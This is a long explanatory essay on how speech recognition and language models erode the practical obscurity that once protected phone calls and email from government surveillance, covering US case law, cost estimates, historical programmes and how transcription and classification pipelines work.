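# AI Monitoring of Calls and Email and the Loss of Practical Obscurity

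## Practical obscurity and how it protects calls and email

Practical obscurity is the protection information has when finding or understanding it is possible but takes so much effort that few people will try. The term comes from American law on public records, where it described criminal histories scattered across the country's courthouses. It also applies to phone calls and email, because spies, police forces and companies have long been able to intercept more than they could listen to or read, and most of what they intercepted went unheard or unread. Speech recognition and language models are changing that by letting software transcribe, sort, summarise and search conversations before a person hears them, or instead of a person. This is usually called automated review, as opposed to human review, in which a person listens or reads.

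Suppose a woman in Ohio talks to her sister in Lyon for nine minutes, mostly about their father's debts. An American intelligence agency records the call and archives it with millions of others. The call has to pass through six stages before it can affect either sister.

1. Access. The agency has to reach the signal, by tapping a cable or by ordering a phone company to hand the call over. Content is what the sisters said. Metadata is who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where. An agency that gathers the communications of many people without suspecting each of them is doing bulk collection.
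2. Storage. Somebody decides to keep the recording, and for how long. Minimisation rules start to apply here: they limit the keeping, use and sharing of communications that are irrelevant or that belong to protected persons, which for American agencies chiefly means Americans.
3. Conversion to text. Nobody can search raw audio for a word. A typist or a program has to write the words down first. Email skips this stage.
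4. Selection. Something has to pick this call out of the millions. It may be a query, meaning a search of communications that the agency has already collected ("every call from this number in March"), or a program that scores each call as it comes in.
5. Human review. An analyst listens, or reads the transcript, and decides whether it means anything.
6. Action. The analyst writes a report, a police force opens a file, a border officer starts asking questions.

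For most of the history of wiretapping, the sisters' call would have stopped at the second stage, because every later stage required trained listeners and there were never enough of them. Software can now do the conversion and selection, and where nobody requires human review, it can also act on the results.

People disagree about where in this chain surveillance begins, and they use the word "collect" in different senses. *What Does Privacy Mean Now*, an essay on language models and domestic spying, describes a 2013 Senate hearing at which James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, was asked whether the National Security Agency collects any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. He later explained that to him collecting meant taking the book off the library shelf and opening it. By that definition, a call that is stored but unheard has not been collected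 yet. In the ordinary sense, it was collected at the first stage, whether or not a program's reading can intrude on anyone.

### Searches and Section 702

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police conduct a search if they physically intrude on someone's property to get information, or if they invade an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. They then generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause. The amendment does not restrict police conduct that isn't a search. The second test grew out of *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about an FBI listening device on a telephone booth, so the content of calls has long been protected. *Katz* did not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public", and under the third-party doctrine courts treated records held by a bank or phone company in much the same way.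 The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed that doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police hunting a bank robber in Virginia had used a "geofence" warrant, which made Google produce data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of the robbery. An appeals panel found that this was not a search, because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of location data to Google. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that it was a search. As Macdonald (2026) points out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*, the ruling does not ban police access to such histories.

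Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets US agencies target foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be abroad, in order to get foreign intelligence, and compel American phone and internet companies to help. No judge approves the individual targets. A special court reviews the categories of intelligence sought and the agencies' rules for targeting, minimisation and queries. Agencies may not target Americans, or target a foreigner as a pretext for reaching a particular American. But if the sister in Lyon is a target, the archive also holds the Ohio sister's side of their calls, though nobody suspects the Ohio sister of anything. An analyst can later query the archive for her name or number. When the law comes up for renewal, Congress keeps fighting over whether that query should require a warrant.

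### The rap sheet case

The phrase "practical obscurity" entered the law through a lawsuit over a reporter's request for FBI records on a businessman named Charles Medico. *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox* (Davis, 2001) reports that Medico's family company had won defence contracts, allegedly in exchange for contributions to a congressman, Daniel Flood, and that the Pennsylvania Crime Commission described the company as dominated by organised crime. A CBS reporter used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, to request the FBI's "rap sheets" on the Medico brothers: their arrests, charges, convictions and jail terms. The FBI released the dead brothers' sheets but withheld Charles's because he was alive. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the losing party for which the case is named, the requesters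 sued in 1979 and the case was finally decided ten years later.

In 1989 the Supreme Court held that there is a privacy interest in a rap sheet even though every entry on it is public somewhere, reversing an appeals court that had found none. Justice Stevens wrote that there is "a vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country might turn up and a computerised summary in one place. *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), the U.S. Department of Justice's guidance to federal agencies, identifies the central step in the Court's reasoning, which is that nobody would have needed the Freedom of Information Act to get the facts if they had really been "freely available". The Court also held that the Act exists to expose the conduct of government, and that one citizen's arrests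 reveal nothing direct about that.

Davis thinks the result is perverse because it makes public documents effectively private when they are hard to find. He borrows a scenario from Harry Hammitt, a specialist in the Act, in which a news organisation sends reporters to every courthouse, types up what they find and builds the same database. The organisation would not legally have invaded anyone's privacy.

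The ruling has two limits for anyone who wants to apply it to phone calls. It interprets one exemption in one statute, so it creates no constitutional right. It also protected Medico from reporters but not from the FBI, which had his complete rap sheet on file throughout.

### From court files to a theory

Later scholars extended the idea from courthouse records to online information. In *The Case for Online Obscurity*, Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) define information as obscure online if it lacks one or more of four factors essential to finding or understanding it. Search visibility means a search can find the information, unprotected access means no password or privacy setting restricts who can open it, identification means it points to a particular person, and clarity means an outsider can understand it. *Making the Case for Online Obscurity and Less Anonymity*, an article from the privacy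 profession's association, IAPP, illustrates a lack of clarity with a post worded so that only friends or family will understand it.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, then worked with the philosopher Evan Selinger to apply the definition to government surveillance. Their paper, *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015), defines obscurity in terms of transaction costs, the time, money and trouble it takes to find information or make sense of it. When information is hard to get, only people who think it is worth the effort go after it. Obscurity therefore makes discovery less likely, though a determined searcher will still get through. Hartzog and Selinger argue that the debate over government surveillance is mostly about obscurity. Few people want to bar the state from ever learning a given fact, and most want learning it to be hard but possible. A warrant requirement and strong encryption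 look like very different remedies, but both work by making information harder to get.

*United States v. Jones* (2012) can be read as applying the same reasoning, though without the term "practical obscurity". Police had put a GPS tracker on a suspect's car and recorded over 2,000 pages of location data in 28 days. Any officer may follow a car down a public road, but Justice Alito, in a separate opinion, was troubled because people had relied on police being unable to follow everyone for weeks at a time.

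Obscurity is easy to confuse with secrecy, confidentiality and anonymity. If the sisters tell nobody about the debts, the debts are a secret. If they tell a lawyer, who has a duty not to repeat it, they have confidentiality. If they post the story online under a false name, they have anonymity, because readers can't connect it to them. Obscurity requires none of these. Two people talking in a restaurant can be overheard by strangers who can see their faces and don't owe them silence, yet they are reasonably safe because no one is bothering to listen. Obscurity can also be lost without anyone telling a secret or breaking a duty, just because searching got better.

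### A court file, an inbox and a recording

The four factors sort three cases quite differently. The last column describes the call before anyone has transcribed it.

| | Paper court file | Ten-year-old inbox at a provider | Archived call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search visibility | A clerk's index, one courthouse at a time | Keyword search of everything | By number and date only |
| Access | Open to anyone who makes the trip | Password, company policy, legal process | Already in the agency's hands |
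| Identification | Full name | Full name | A phone number; the speaker is a guess |
| Clarity | High | Readable, though the context has faded | Bad lines, dialect, family shorthand |

The only thing protecting a court file is the effort it takes to see it. Anyone may legally read one, but hardly anyone does. Each file also takes about as much effort as the last, since a trip to one courthouse doesn't make the next trip any easier.

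An email inbox is much less obscure than people tend to assume, because it has been searchable since the day its owner opened it. Its remaining obscurity comes from the quantity of mail and the need to guess the right keyword. Its protection therefore depends almost entirely on restricting access, which the law helps to do. In *Chatrie*, Justice Kagan likened location data to emails, photographs and documents, as ABC News' *Supreme Court limits use of 'geofence warrants' amid cellphone data privacy concerns* (2026) reports, and the comparison only works if email is already considered clearly private. But anyone who does get in, with a warrant or a stolen password, faces few further obstacles.

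With the call, by contrast, the access barrier has already fallen, because the agency holds the recording. The sisters' conversation stays obscure because nobody can search audio and because a stranger would understand little of two sisters talking about "the thing with Papa." Transcription and language models can weaken both of these barriers. Unlike a trip to the courthouse, one transcription run makes every call in the archive searchable.

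### What carries over to private communications

Lawyers developed the concept of practical obscurity for records that anyone may read, which phone calls are not. I think the literature's causal claim, that information is protected when finding it takes effort, still holds for calls, because effort deters any searcher.

An agency with ten million recordings and forty linguists is in roughly the same position as the CBS reporter. It is entitled to look, but searching everything would take too much work. In that sense, a conversation can be obscure even to someone who already has it on disk. The point about compilation also applies, since a one-page summary of a thousand calls reveals more than any single call does. But this takes the idea further than the Supreme Court did in 1989, whose ruling did not restrict the holder of the data.

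Other parts of the idea do not apply to calls. Wiretap law, the phone company's duties and the Fourth Amendment already protect a call in ways that a court file was never protected, so obscurity is a secondary protection that covers only what those let through. The sisters also do nothing to create this obscurity. Someone posting online can pick a pseudonym or tighten a privacy setting, while a caller usually doesn't know that the archive exists.

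The best-known arguments against obscurity also don't apply to private calls and email. Davis worries that reporters will be less able to see what government is doing. Hartzog and Selinger cite other critics, including Brian Wassom, who doubts that obscurity is enforceable in a legal system that forbids restrictions on speech, and Heidi Reamer Anderson, who thinks its defenders undervalue the benefits of exposure. These are arguments for the public's access to facts, and the public has no claim to hear two sisters discuss their father. The competing claim comes from security, because the archive may contain a call about a bomb.

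### Is anyone entitled to an accident?

One objection to protecting practical obscurity is that no legislature chose it; intelligence agencies simply had too few people to listen to every call. On this view, if an analyst may lawfully play the sisters' call, they lose nothing they were owed when a machine finds it faster. History gives the objection some support. *Privacy, Power, and the Self* (2026), drawing on Sarah Igo's history of privacy in America, observes that over the past century the private sphere has grown in some directions and shrunk in others, with no consistent principle behind the changes. Sex between consenting adults, for example, was a matter for the criminal law well into the twentieth century. It is therefore unclear why the amount of obscurity people happened to have in, say, 1995 should be the right amount.

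One reply is that people have come to rely on practical obscurity. Hartzog and Selinger quote Jim Harper's remark that it has shaped where people go, whom they see and what they say. They add Harry Surden's point that lawmakers often left an interest without legal protection because it was already difficult to violate. When that difficulty disappears, so does the protection, without anyone having decided to remove it. Courts sometimes respond to such changes. The legal scholar Orin Kerr describes a pattern of "equilibrium adjustment", in which the Supreme Court tends to raise Fourth Amendment protection when technology makes evidence much easier to get, and to lower it when technology makes evidence harder to get. Defenders of obscurity can appeal to this principle, but so can police who face encrypted phones.

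These replies show that the loss calls for a decision, but not that the old level of obscurity was correct. Showing that requires an account of what obscurity is good for. By 2026 the theory had grown into a case for a legal right to obscurity, which tries to supply that account. The case rests on human dignity. It argues that without some obscurity people cannot speak freely, join a protest or form close relationships, because anything they do may be used against them. Governments would have three duties, borrowed from human rights law: to refrain from eroding obscurity unreasonably, to stop others from eroding it, and to provide the means to keep it. The proposal is for a patchwork of rules rather than a single constitutional clause. The rules include an outright ban on facial recognition and a system that lets victims of stalking remove themselves from data brokers' files with one request.

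The most useful part for calls and email is the proposed test. Courts would ask whether a given kind of visibility foreseeably damages those capacities, instead of whether people expect to be visible, because people expect less privacy as surveillance spreads. Applied to the archive, the test would count against transcribing everything merely because transcription is cheap. How much obscurity is enough remains an open question, and the worked examples concern faces and home addresses more than conversations.

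### Does intelligence dissolve privacy anyway?

A more fatalistic view is that rules of this sort will fail. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an essay prompted by Anthropic's refusal to allow domestic bulk surveillance with its models, argues that cheap intelligence leads to more recording, more processing of existing records, and much shrewder interpretation. What counts as a reasonable search has always depended partly on cost. Innocent people have been protected because checking the phone records of everyone in Los Angeles after each murder would waste investigators' time. If a language model can do the checking at a small fraction of the cost, looking at a hundred times as many records may start to seem sensible.

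Interpretation goes further, because it works on things people never hid. The essay's example is a neural network that Wang and Kosinski trained in 2018 to tell gay from straight people in dating photographs. On a set of pictures with equal numbers of each, it was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human judges. Critics answered that the network was mostly detecting differences in hairstyle and dress. A reader's reply under the essay gives a more ordinary example, from a student game of mock assassination. The reader found the target's course on Facebook, worked out which lecture she had to attend, and "killed" her an hour after the game began. Another player had been quicker with the same method, which took nothing but effort.

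The essay describes three ways a society can respond once hidden things become obvious. It can accept them, purge the people they expose, or pretend not to know. The author distrusts pretence but concedes that anti-discrimination law depends on it. The essay predicts that terrorism and great-power rivalry will force the adoption of mass surveillance, and that lesser uses will follow. It recommends making laws match how people actually behave, monitoring those who conduct the surveillance, and starting to live as if observed.

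Much of this looks right for writing that is already public. The essay's readers discuss how the journalist Kelsey Piper discovered that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her as the author of unpublished text, which means the identification factor no longer protects anyone with a large body of published prose. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, the blogger jefftk suggests having a model rephrase anonymous writing in Piper's style, but says the most future-proof option is not to write anonymously at all.

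The argument is weaker for calls. No model can interpret a recording that was never made or has been deleted, so law and engineering can still limit the first two stages. Pretending not to know is also a more robust practice than the essay suggests. Minimisation and query rules formalise it by forbidding people to look at material they could access, and a log of queries can show whether they complied. These rules depend on the good faith of whoever holds the archive, whereas the protection once provided by a shortage of listeners did not.

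The prediction that urgent uses will lead to all the others is a claim about politics, and the record is mixed. In *Chatrie*, the police had a cheap and effective tool for catching a robber. The Court still held that the Fourth Amendment applied to its use, but left the police free to use it with a valid warrant.

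## How the cost of human listeners limited surveillance

Many privacy scholars hold that a shortage of listeners used to protect callers, and that the law should now do what the shortage did. The argument has five steps:

1. Making sense of an intercepted call or letter took human labour.
2. Agencies never had enough of that labour.
3. They therefore had to choose whom to monitor, and left nearly everyone else alone.
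4. People, and the lawmakers who represent them, came to rely on that limit.
5. When the cost falls, law has to supply the limit that cost used to supply.

There is quite good historical evidence that surveillance took a lot of human labour and that listeners were in short supply. It is much less clear that anyone relied on this shortage, or that the law must make up for its loss.

### What it costs to listen

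The best public figures come from American criminal wiretaps, because Congress requires a yearly count. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* (2026) lists 1,735 wiretaps authorised by federal and state judges, in a country of some 340 million people. The taps that police installed ran for 47 days on average. The 804 with cost data cost an average of $92,963 each to install and monitor. That comes to about $2,000 a day, but this is a very rough estimate because the two averages cover different sets of taps.

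The average bill includes wages and other costs such as equipment, but equipment alone can hardly account for a sum that large. At $50 an hour for an agent's time, an estimate from 2014, $2,000 pays for forty hours, or five people working eight-hour shifts. At today's wages it pays for fewer. These agents can have a lot to review. The busiest federal tap of 2025, in a Californian murder investigation, took in 298,626 messages in 90 days, or more than 3,300 a day. The most expensive, in a Michigan drugs case, cost $2,806,000 over 90 days.

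The average cost of a wiretap rose 15% in 2025, although recording and storing a call now costs almost nothing. This is partly because the federal wiretap statute of 1968 requires officers to minimise the interception of conversations that the judge's order doesn't cover. With voice calls, police usually do this by having someone listen live. The monitor hears the start of a call, switches off if, for example, two sisters are discussing their father's debts, and checks back periodically in case they have started talking about cocaine.

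The statute doesn't require a person to do this. It allows minimisation after the fact when a conversation is in code or a foreign language and no expert is at hand, and prosecutors treat text messages in much the same way. In *Scott v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a tap on which agents had intercepted virtually every call, though only about 40% of the calls concerned drugs, because it found their conduct objectively reasonable. The law therefore encourages live monitoring without quite requiring it, and a police department could argue that software would sort the calls better. Wiretaps are expensive partly by design, since Congress chose a rule that takes labour to follow.

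No such rule requires an intelligence agency to keep a listener in place. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), a news release, notes that the wiretap figures exclude interception under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Under that Act, minimisation generally comes after the recording, so the agency can store the call first and pay for a listener only if somebody wants to know what it contains.

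At $2,000 a day per person, monitoring one American in a thousand would cost about $250 billion a year. This estimate is rough, because a programme that large would cost less per person, but it shows why nobody needed a law against using human monitors on that scale.

### Whom the shortage protected

Brazeal argues in *Mass Seizure and Mass Search* that when surveillance relied on paper records and human labour, the cost of that labour severely limited how much of the public a state could watch. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, could not have afforded to bug every home, let alone pay people to listen in.

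The Stasi came closer to mass surveillance than anyone else had. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of some 16 million, or roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, as well as well over 100,000 informers. At the same ratio, the United States would have nearly 1.9 million secret police. About 2,200 of the staff inspected the post, and they opened roughly 90,000 letters a day, around forty each. Most of the country's mail still went unopened. The Stasi's record supports the claim that scarce labour limited surveillance, but it also shows that a government willing to pay for the labour could still carry out a great deal of it.

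American agencies had smaller staffs and had to be more selective. In the mid-1970s a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated them and exposed two long-running programmes. In one, the CIA had access in New York to mail between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1953 to 1973. A small team of officers had about 28 million letters available to them. They photographed the outsides of about 2.7 million and opened about 215,000, fewer than one in a hundred of the total. They picked some from a watch list and others more or less at random.

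The other programme, SHAMROCK, ran from 1945 to 1975. Three telegraph companies gave the National Security Agency and its predecessors copies of international telegrams, and by the last years analysts were reviewing about 150,000 a month. In the 1960s the companies began moving from paper to magnetic tape, so a computer could pick out telegrams containing a given name. Officers had to steam letters open one at a time, but nobody had to handle the telegrams that the computer didn't select. Computers had begun to take over the work of selecting machine-readable text half a century before language models, but selecting speech still required human labour.

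Similar limits applied outside communications. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, government databases used to be separate and slow to search, which restricted how many people the authorities could investigate at once.

The shortage of agents did not protect Martin Luther King, because the FBI chose to assign agents to him. It tapped his home and offices, hid microphones in his hotel rooms, and mailed him a recording with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. Justice Alito's opinion in the GPS case *United States v. Jones* also leaves room for intensive surveillance of selected targets. It does not decide whether long tracking would be a search when police are investigating "extraordinary offenses", since they might have managed such tracking with older methods.

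This objection is right, and it narrows the claim that cost protected people. The cost of listeners protected people whom officials did not think worth monitoring, but not the dissidents and opposition leaders who most needed protection from the state. Only legal limits and technical barriers could help them. Cheap review removes the protection that everyone else had, including people who happen to be on the other end of a target's calls and people who will interest an agency only ten years later. For example, the FBI could not go back and listen to the phone calls King made as a student, because nobody had recorded them.

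### Did anyone rely on it?

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) gives the fullest account of reliance. Surden begins by observing that law is only one way to discourage conduct. A law can discourage trespassing by threatening a fine, and a fence can do so by being hard to climb. People build fences on purpose, but many barriers are by-products of the state of technology. Surden calls these latent structural constraints. For example, strangers can't see inside a closed bag from across the street, so no legislature needs to forbid it.

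Surden then borrows a definition from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, under which a person has a right when other people have a duty to refrain from doing something. A cost that reliably stops them from doing it gives the person something that works like a right, which Surden calls a structural right. It is stronger than a legal right in one way, because people can break a law and be punished later, but they can't carry out a search they can't afford. It is also more fragile, because a new technology can remove the cost. Surden calls the result a "rights-shift" and compares it to repealing a privacy statute without a vote.

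In a concurring opinion in the Supreme Court case *US v. Jones* (2012), Justice Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car continuously for four weeks used to take a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could justify the expense. Alito concluded that tracking Jones this way was a search because people didn't expect tracking on that scale. Three other justices joined his opinion. Justice Sotomayor agreed in a separate opinion that long-term tracking intrudes on people's expectations of privacy in most investigations. But the Court decided the case on the narrower ground that the police had trespassed on the car to attach a GPS tracker.

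There is little evidence that people had such expectations. Kerr has objected elsewhere that some people guess surveillance is common and others guess it is rare, but hardly anyone knows. Surden concedes that society often comes to depend on these barriers "arbitrarily", because of whatever technology happened to exist, and without deliberation. This kind of reliance is hard to distinguish from not having thought about the matter.

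Surden's claim about reliance doesn't describe well what callers believed, but it plausibly explains gaps in the law, since lawmakers had no need to forbid surveillance that was already too hard to carry out.

Congress restricted wiretapping in 1934 and again in 1968, even though the cost of human listeners already limited it. That cost better explains the gaps in the law on large foreign-intelligence archives. When Congress wrote the rules for those archives in 2008, it could still assume that analysts would hear only a small part of what the agencies recorded.

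### Putting a price on the change

Alito's argument depends on falling costs, but he gives no figures. Bankston and Soltani (2014) set out to supply them in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. The title refers to Alito's joke that eighteenth-century police could have matched a GPS tracker only by hiding a very small and very patient constable in the suspect's coach.

Bankston and Soltani begin with an FBI agent of average experience, whose pay and benefits come to $130,962 a year, or about $50 an hour over 2,600 working hours. Following someone for long without being noticed takes about five agents, which costs about $250 an hour. They add the cost of fuel, service fees and the time it takes to attach and remove a device. They leave out the cost of buying equipment, which the police spread over many cases.

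| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 |
| Five agents on foot, covert | $250 | $250 |
| Five cars, covert | $275 | $275 |
| Radio beeper, followed by one car | $113 | $105 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the carrier | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

From these figures they derive a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. Tracking someone with a beeper costs somewhat under half as much as tailing them with five cars, so it is acceptable under this rule, and the Supreme Court had allowed police to follow a beeper along public roads. Four weeks of tracking costs nearly 300 times as much with a beeper as with a GPS device, so GPS tracking violates the expectation of privacy. When the Court decided *Jones*,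 the FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use. Covertly tailing that many people would have taken 15,000 agents on duty around the clock, more than the 13,785 the Bureau employed.

Bankston and Soltani built the rule from these cases, so its fit with them is not much of a test. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. The rule also has a loophole, because they compare each technique only with the generation just before it. Two successive fivefold falls in cost would both pass, although together they cut the cost by a factor of twenty-five.

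Bankston and Soltani count the cost of acquiring a suspect's location but not the cost of reviewing the information afterwards. This omission matters little for location data, but reviewing is most of the work of monitoring telephone calls. A nine-minute call takes at least nine minutes to hear, and longer if the listener has to translate. At $50 an hour, nine minutes of listening costs $7.50, so hearing ten million such calls once would cost $75 million. Forty linguists each working 2,600 hours a year would need more than fourteen years to hear them all.

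The tenfold rule would therefore miss the change that matters here if it counted only the cost of acquisition. An agency that starts transcribing an archive it already holds acquires nothing new, so its collection cost stays the same. If the rule also counted review, the total cost would easily fall tenfold, since software does the work for a tiny fraction of a listener's wage. Counting review seems the natural extension of the rule, but it is not Bankston and Soltani's, since they left communications surveillance to later work. They wrote the rule for the moment of collection, and this extension would apply it to what an agency does with calls afterward.

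### Should the law make up the difference?

Courts often compensate for new technology. *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) illustrates this with an imaginary "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. Inventions then help criminals, police or both, and judges respond. Cars helped criminals, so the police may search a car without the warrant they would need for a house. Telephones helped both sides, and the Supreme Court left calls unprotected in *Olmstead* (1928) but protected them in *Katz* (1967).

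In Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr treats equilibrium adjustment as more than a description, calling it the Supreme Court's "adopted methodology" and citing *Riley* (2014), on searching the phones of people under arrest, and *Carpenter* (2018), on phone location records. Kerr also thinks that judges should generally wait until a technology has settled down, because early rulings are likely to be wrong. Waiting may be wise, but after *Olmstead*, only statutes protected callers' conversations for 39 years, until *Katz* extended constitutional protection to them.

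Equilibrium-adjustment needs a baseline, and critics doubt that there is a good one. Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, argues that the theory tries to preserve the balance of some hypothetical early period, and so has all the problems of reading the Constitution as its framers did. Kerr, in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment*, replies that the baseline need not be 1791 and can be any time before the relevant change. Kerr grants that judges can choose different baselines and adjust in different ways, so the theory frames a dispute but does not always settle it.

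With calls, the outcome depends almost entirely on which year's balance a judge chooses to restore. In 1791 a conversation left no record. In 1965 the police could tap a line but had to listen to it. By 2005 an agency could store calls in bulk and look them up by number. A judge who restored the balance of 2005 would allow the archive and restrict only the transcription, while one who restored the balance of 1965 might not allow the archive. Kerr's theory therefore supports tightening the rules when listening becomes cheap, but it doesn't determine how much to tighten them.

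*Ending the Zero-Sum Game* rejects the idea of a balance. Simmons argues that police work resembles an industry more than a contest, and that a good method produces a lot of crime control for what it costs. The costs are the money that the police spend and the privacy that other people lose. The benefits are the chances of convicting the right person and of preventing a crime, each weighted by the crime's seriousness. Simmons therefore counts cheapness in a method's favour, and says that Alito, who treated it as a reason for suspicion, has the analysis "backward". On this view, everyone is plainly better off when an officer can check a number plate from the car in seconds.

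Simmons argues that courts should look at how much intrusion is actually occurring. He considers the reply that expense alone limits surveillance, since police won't spend a month following someone without good reason. But he finds cost too crude a measure, because cheaper surveillance isn't always more widespread, and widespread surveillance doesn't always intrude enough to require a warrant.

Simmons is surely right about a wiretap that would have happened anyway. If software lets one monitor do the work of five, the public saves money, and the suspect may even gain if the program discards family talk more reliably than a bored detective does. But when the lower price brings in people whom nobody would have paid to monitor, each of them loses privacy. Simmons partly concedes this when discussing cameras. One camera in a park may intrude no more than an officer on patrol, but that becomes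 harder to claim as cameras spread to every public place. Simmons also observes that police forces don't bear the loss of privacy, which gives them a reason to like cheap, intrusive methods. And courts will struggle to measure how much a secret programme intrudes, because the people it monitors rarely know enough to sue.

American courts also struggle to account for the scale of surveillance because of what Brazeal calls the principle of nonaggregation. If collecting one person's records is not a search, then collecting everyone's is not a search either. In 2013 the court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance used this reasoning to uphold the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The principle did little harm while cost limited how many people's records the government could collect. Brazeal finds a precedent for changing course in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). Police were stopping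 and frisking more and more people in the street, and the Supreme Court responded by requiring reasonable suspicion for a brief stop, a lower standard than the probable cause needed for an arrest. Brazeal proposes that courts require reasonable suspicion for less intrusive digital searches and judge mass programmes as a whole.

Rationing searches by law would be a more literal replacement for the scarcity of human listeners. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes numerical limits on how many searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period. Such a limit would force an agency to choose its targets even if listening cost nothing. Applying it to an archive of calls would first require deciding whether one query across ten million conversations counts as one search or ten million. Any workable budget would still let an agency target an individual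 such as Martin Luther King, so a warrant requirement would also be needed.

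## How machines transcribe, sort and search conversations, and what that costs

In *AI and Mass Spying* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective who keeps a man under surveillance reports where he went, whom he met and what he bought, while one who spies on him, by tapping his phone, reports what he said. Surveillance became cheap once phones, bank cards and apps recorded most of that information automatically, but spying stayed expensive because it still needed human listeners. Schneier argues that language models remove that limit. They can summarize an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic, and their owners can run as many copies as they can pay for.

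In a later law-journal version, *AI and Spying*, Schneier writes that the need for human labour has "always" limited mass spying. That is a little too strong, because the richest agencies were already using software to save listeners' time in the 1990s. Language models can take over more of a listener's judgement than those older tools could, and far more organisations can afford them.

### Cheap storage, then word search

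When tape was expensive, an agency recorded a call only if somebody was likely to listen to it. Princeton CITP's *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping* explains that if storage costs almost nothing but analysts remain expensive, it becomes cheapest to record everything and sort it later.

In *Recording Everything*, Villasenor (2011) estimated what it would cost an authoritarian government to store its citizens' phone calls. The estimate assumed that each person spends an hour a day on the phone, recorded at 20 kilobits per second. That comes to 9 megabytes a day, or about 3.3 gigabytes a year, which cost 17 cents to store at 2011 prices. Disks for a year of calls by all 15 million Syrians over the age of 14 would have cost about $2.5 million, and Villasenor expected that to fall to $25,000 by 2020.

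Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive, made the same calculation for the United States after the first reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks. The Internet Archive's *Cost to Store All US Phonecalls Made in a Year* (2013) assumes 300 minutes of calls a month for each of 315 million people, a figure based on Kahle's own family's usage. It counts each two-person call once and assumes uncompressed sound. The result is 272 petabytes a year, costing $27 million to store and about $1.8 million to power. Villasenor assumes six times as much calling per person, but by either estimate a government could easily afford the storage.

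In 2004 the National Security Agency introduced RHINEHART, which let analysts type a word and find recordings in which someone had spoken it. SIDtoday's *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (2006), an article in the agency's internal newsletter, likens such tools to "Google for Voice". Analysts could look for people discussing explosives by searching for "detonator" or "hydrogen peroxide". Persian-speaking analysts who searched for "negotiations" or "America" found an important call about the formation of Iraq's new government. The agency planned to start using a newer system, VoiceRT, in Baghdad that September. Its designers intended it to index a million "cuts" of intercepted speech a day and to identify languages, dialects and speakers.

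The public learned of these systems in May 2015 from an article in The Intercept, which ZNetwork republished. Thomas Drake, a former NSA linguist, recalled that after the attacks of 2001 the agency was collecting far more speech than people could listen to. He said the transcripts were imperfect but searchable. Dan Kaufman of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said of the government's ability to transcribe phone conversations, which are noisy and informal, "We are not very good at that." The leaked documents show extensive use of the systems in Iraq, Afghanistan and Latin America, but leave unclear how much the agency searched Americans' calls this way.

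In *Every Phone in America?*, the economist David Friedman recalls an earlier book in which he suggested that software could transcribe calls and search the transcripts for keywords, leaving people to listen to the few calls of possible interest. The weakness of keyword searches is that an analyst has to guess which words a stranger will use, and then listen to every call that contains them.

### One call, step by step

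Suppose a man calls a friend and says that eleven cousins are coming on Thursday. The friend asks if it's the same price each. The man says yes, but the driver wants his money before they get out, and they should bring coats because it's cold in the back. This call and the results below are invented to illustrate what each kind of software can do.

A program first identifies the language so that the right speech recogniser can transcribe the call. Many newer recognisers do this themselves and can follow speakers who switch languages mid-sentence.

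The recogniser then turns sound into text. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) describes the traditional three-part design. An acoustic model matches the audio to speech sounds, a pronunciation model matches the sounds to letters, and a language model picks the most probable sequence of words. Newer systems usually combine these in one neural network. Both designs rely partly on what people usually say, so when the line is bad they may replace an unusual name with a common word that fits the sentence.

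Next, software marks when each speaker talks. This is easy if the phone company supplies each side of the call as a separate channel. Another program can compare each voice with recordings of known people. This helps identify the speakers in an archived call, because a phone number doesn't show who picked up.

The call is now text, so it can be searched by keyword. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, explains the index behind an ordinary search engine, which is a list of terms with a list of every document that contains each one. A search for "passport" uses that word's list instead of reading the whole archive. But a search for "passport", "border", "visa" and "smuggle" won't find the call about the cousins. Adding "cousins" and "driver" would find it, along with an enormous number of calls about family visits.

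A language model can classify the call from the whole transcript. An analyst might tell it to flag conversations in which people seem to be arranging illegal transport for money. A capable model would probably flag this one, because people don't normally pay a fixed price per cousin and the passengers are travelling in the back of a cold vehicle. None of these details is suspicious by itself, and a keyword list couldn't easily combine them. The model could also be wrong, because nothing in the transcript rules out that the cousins are wedding guests sharing the cost of an unheated van.

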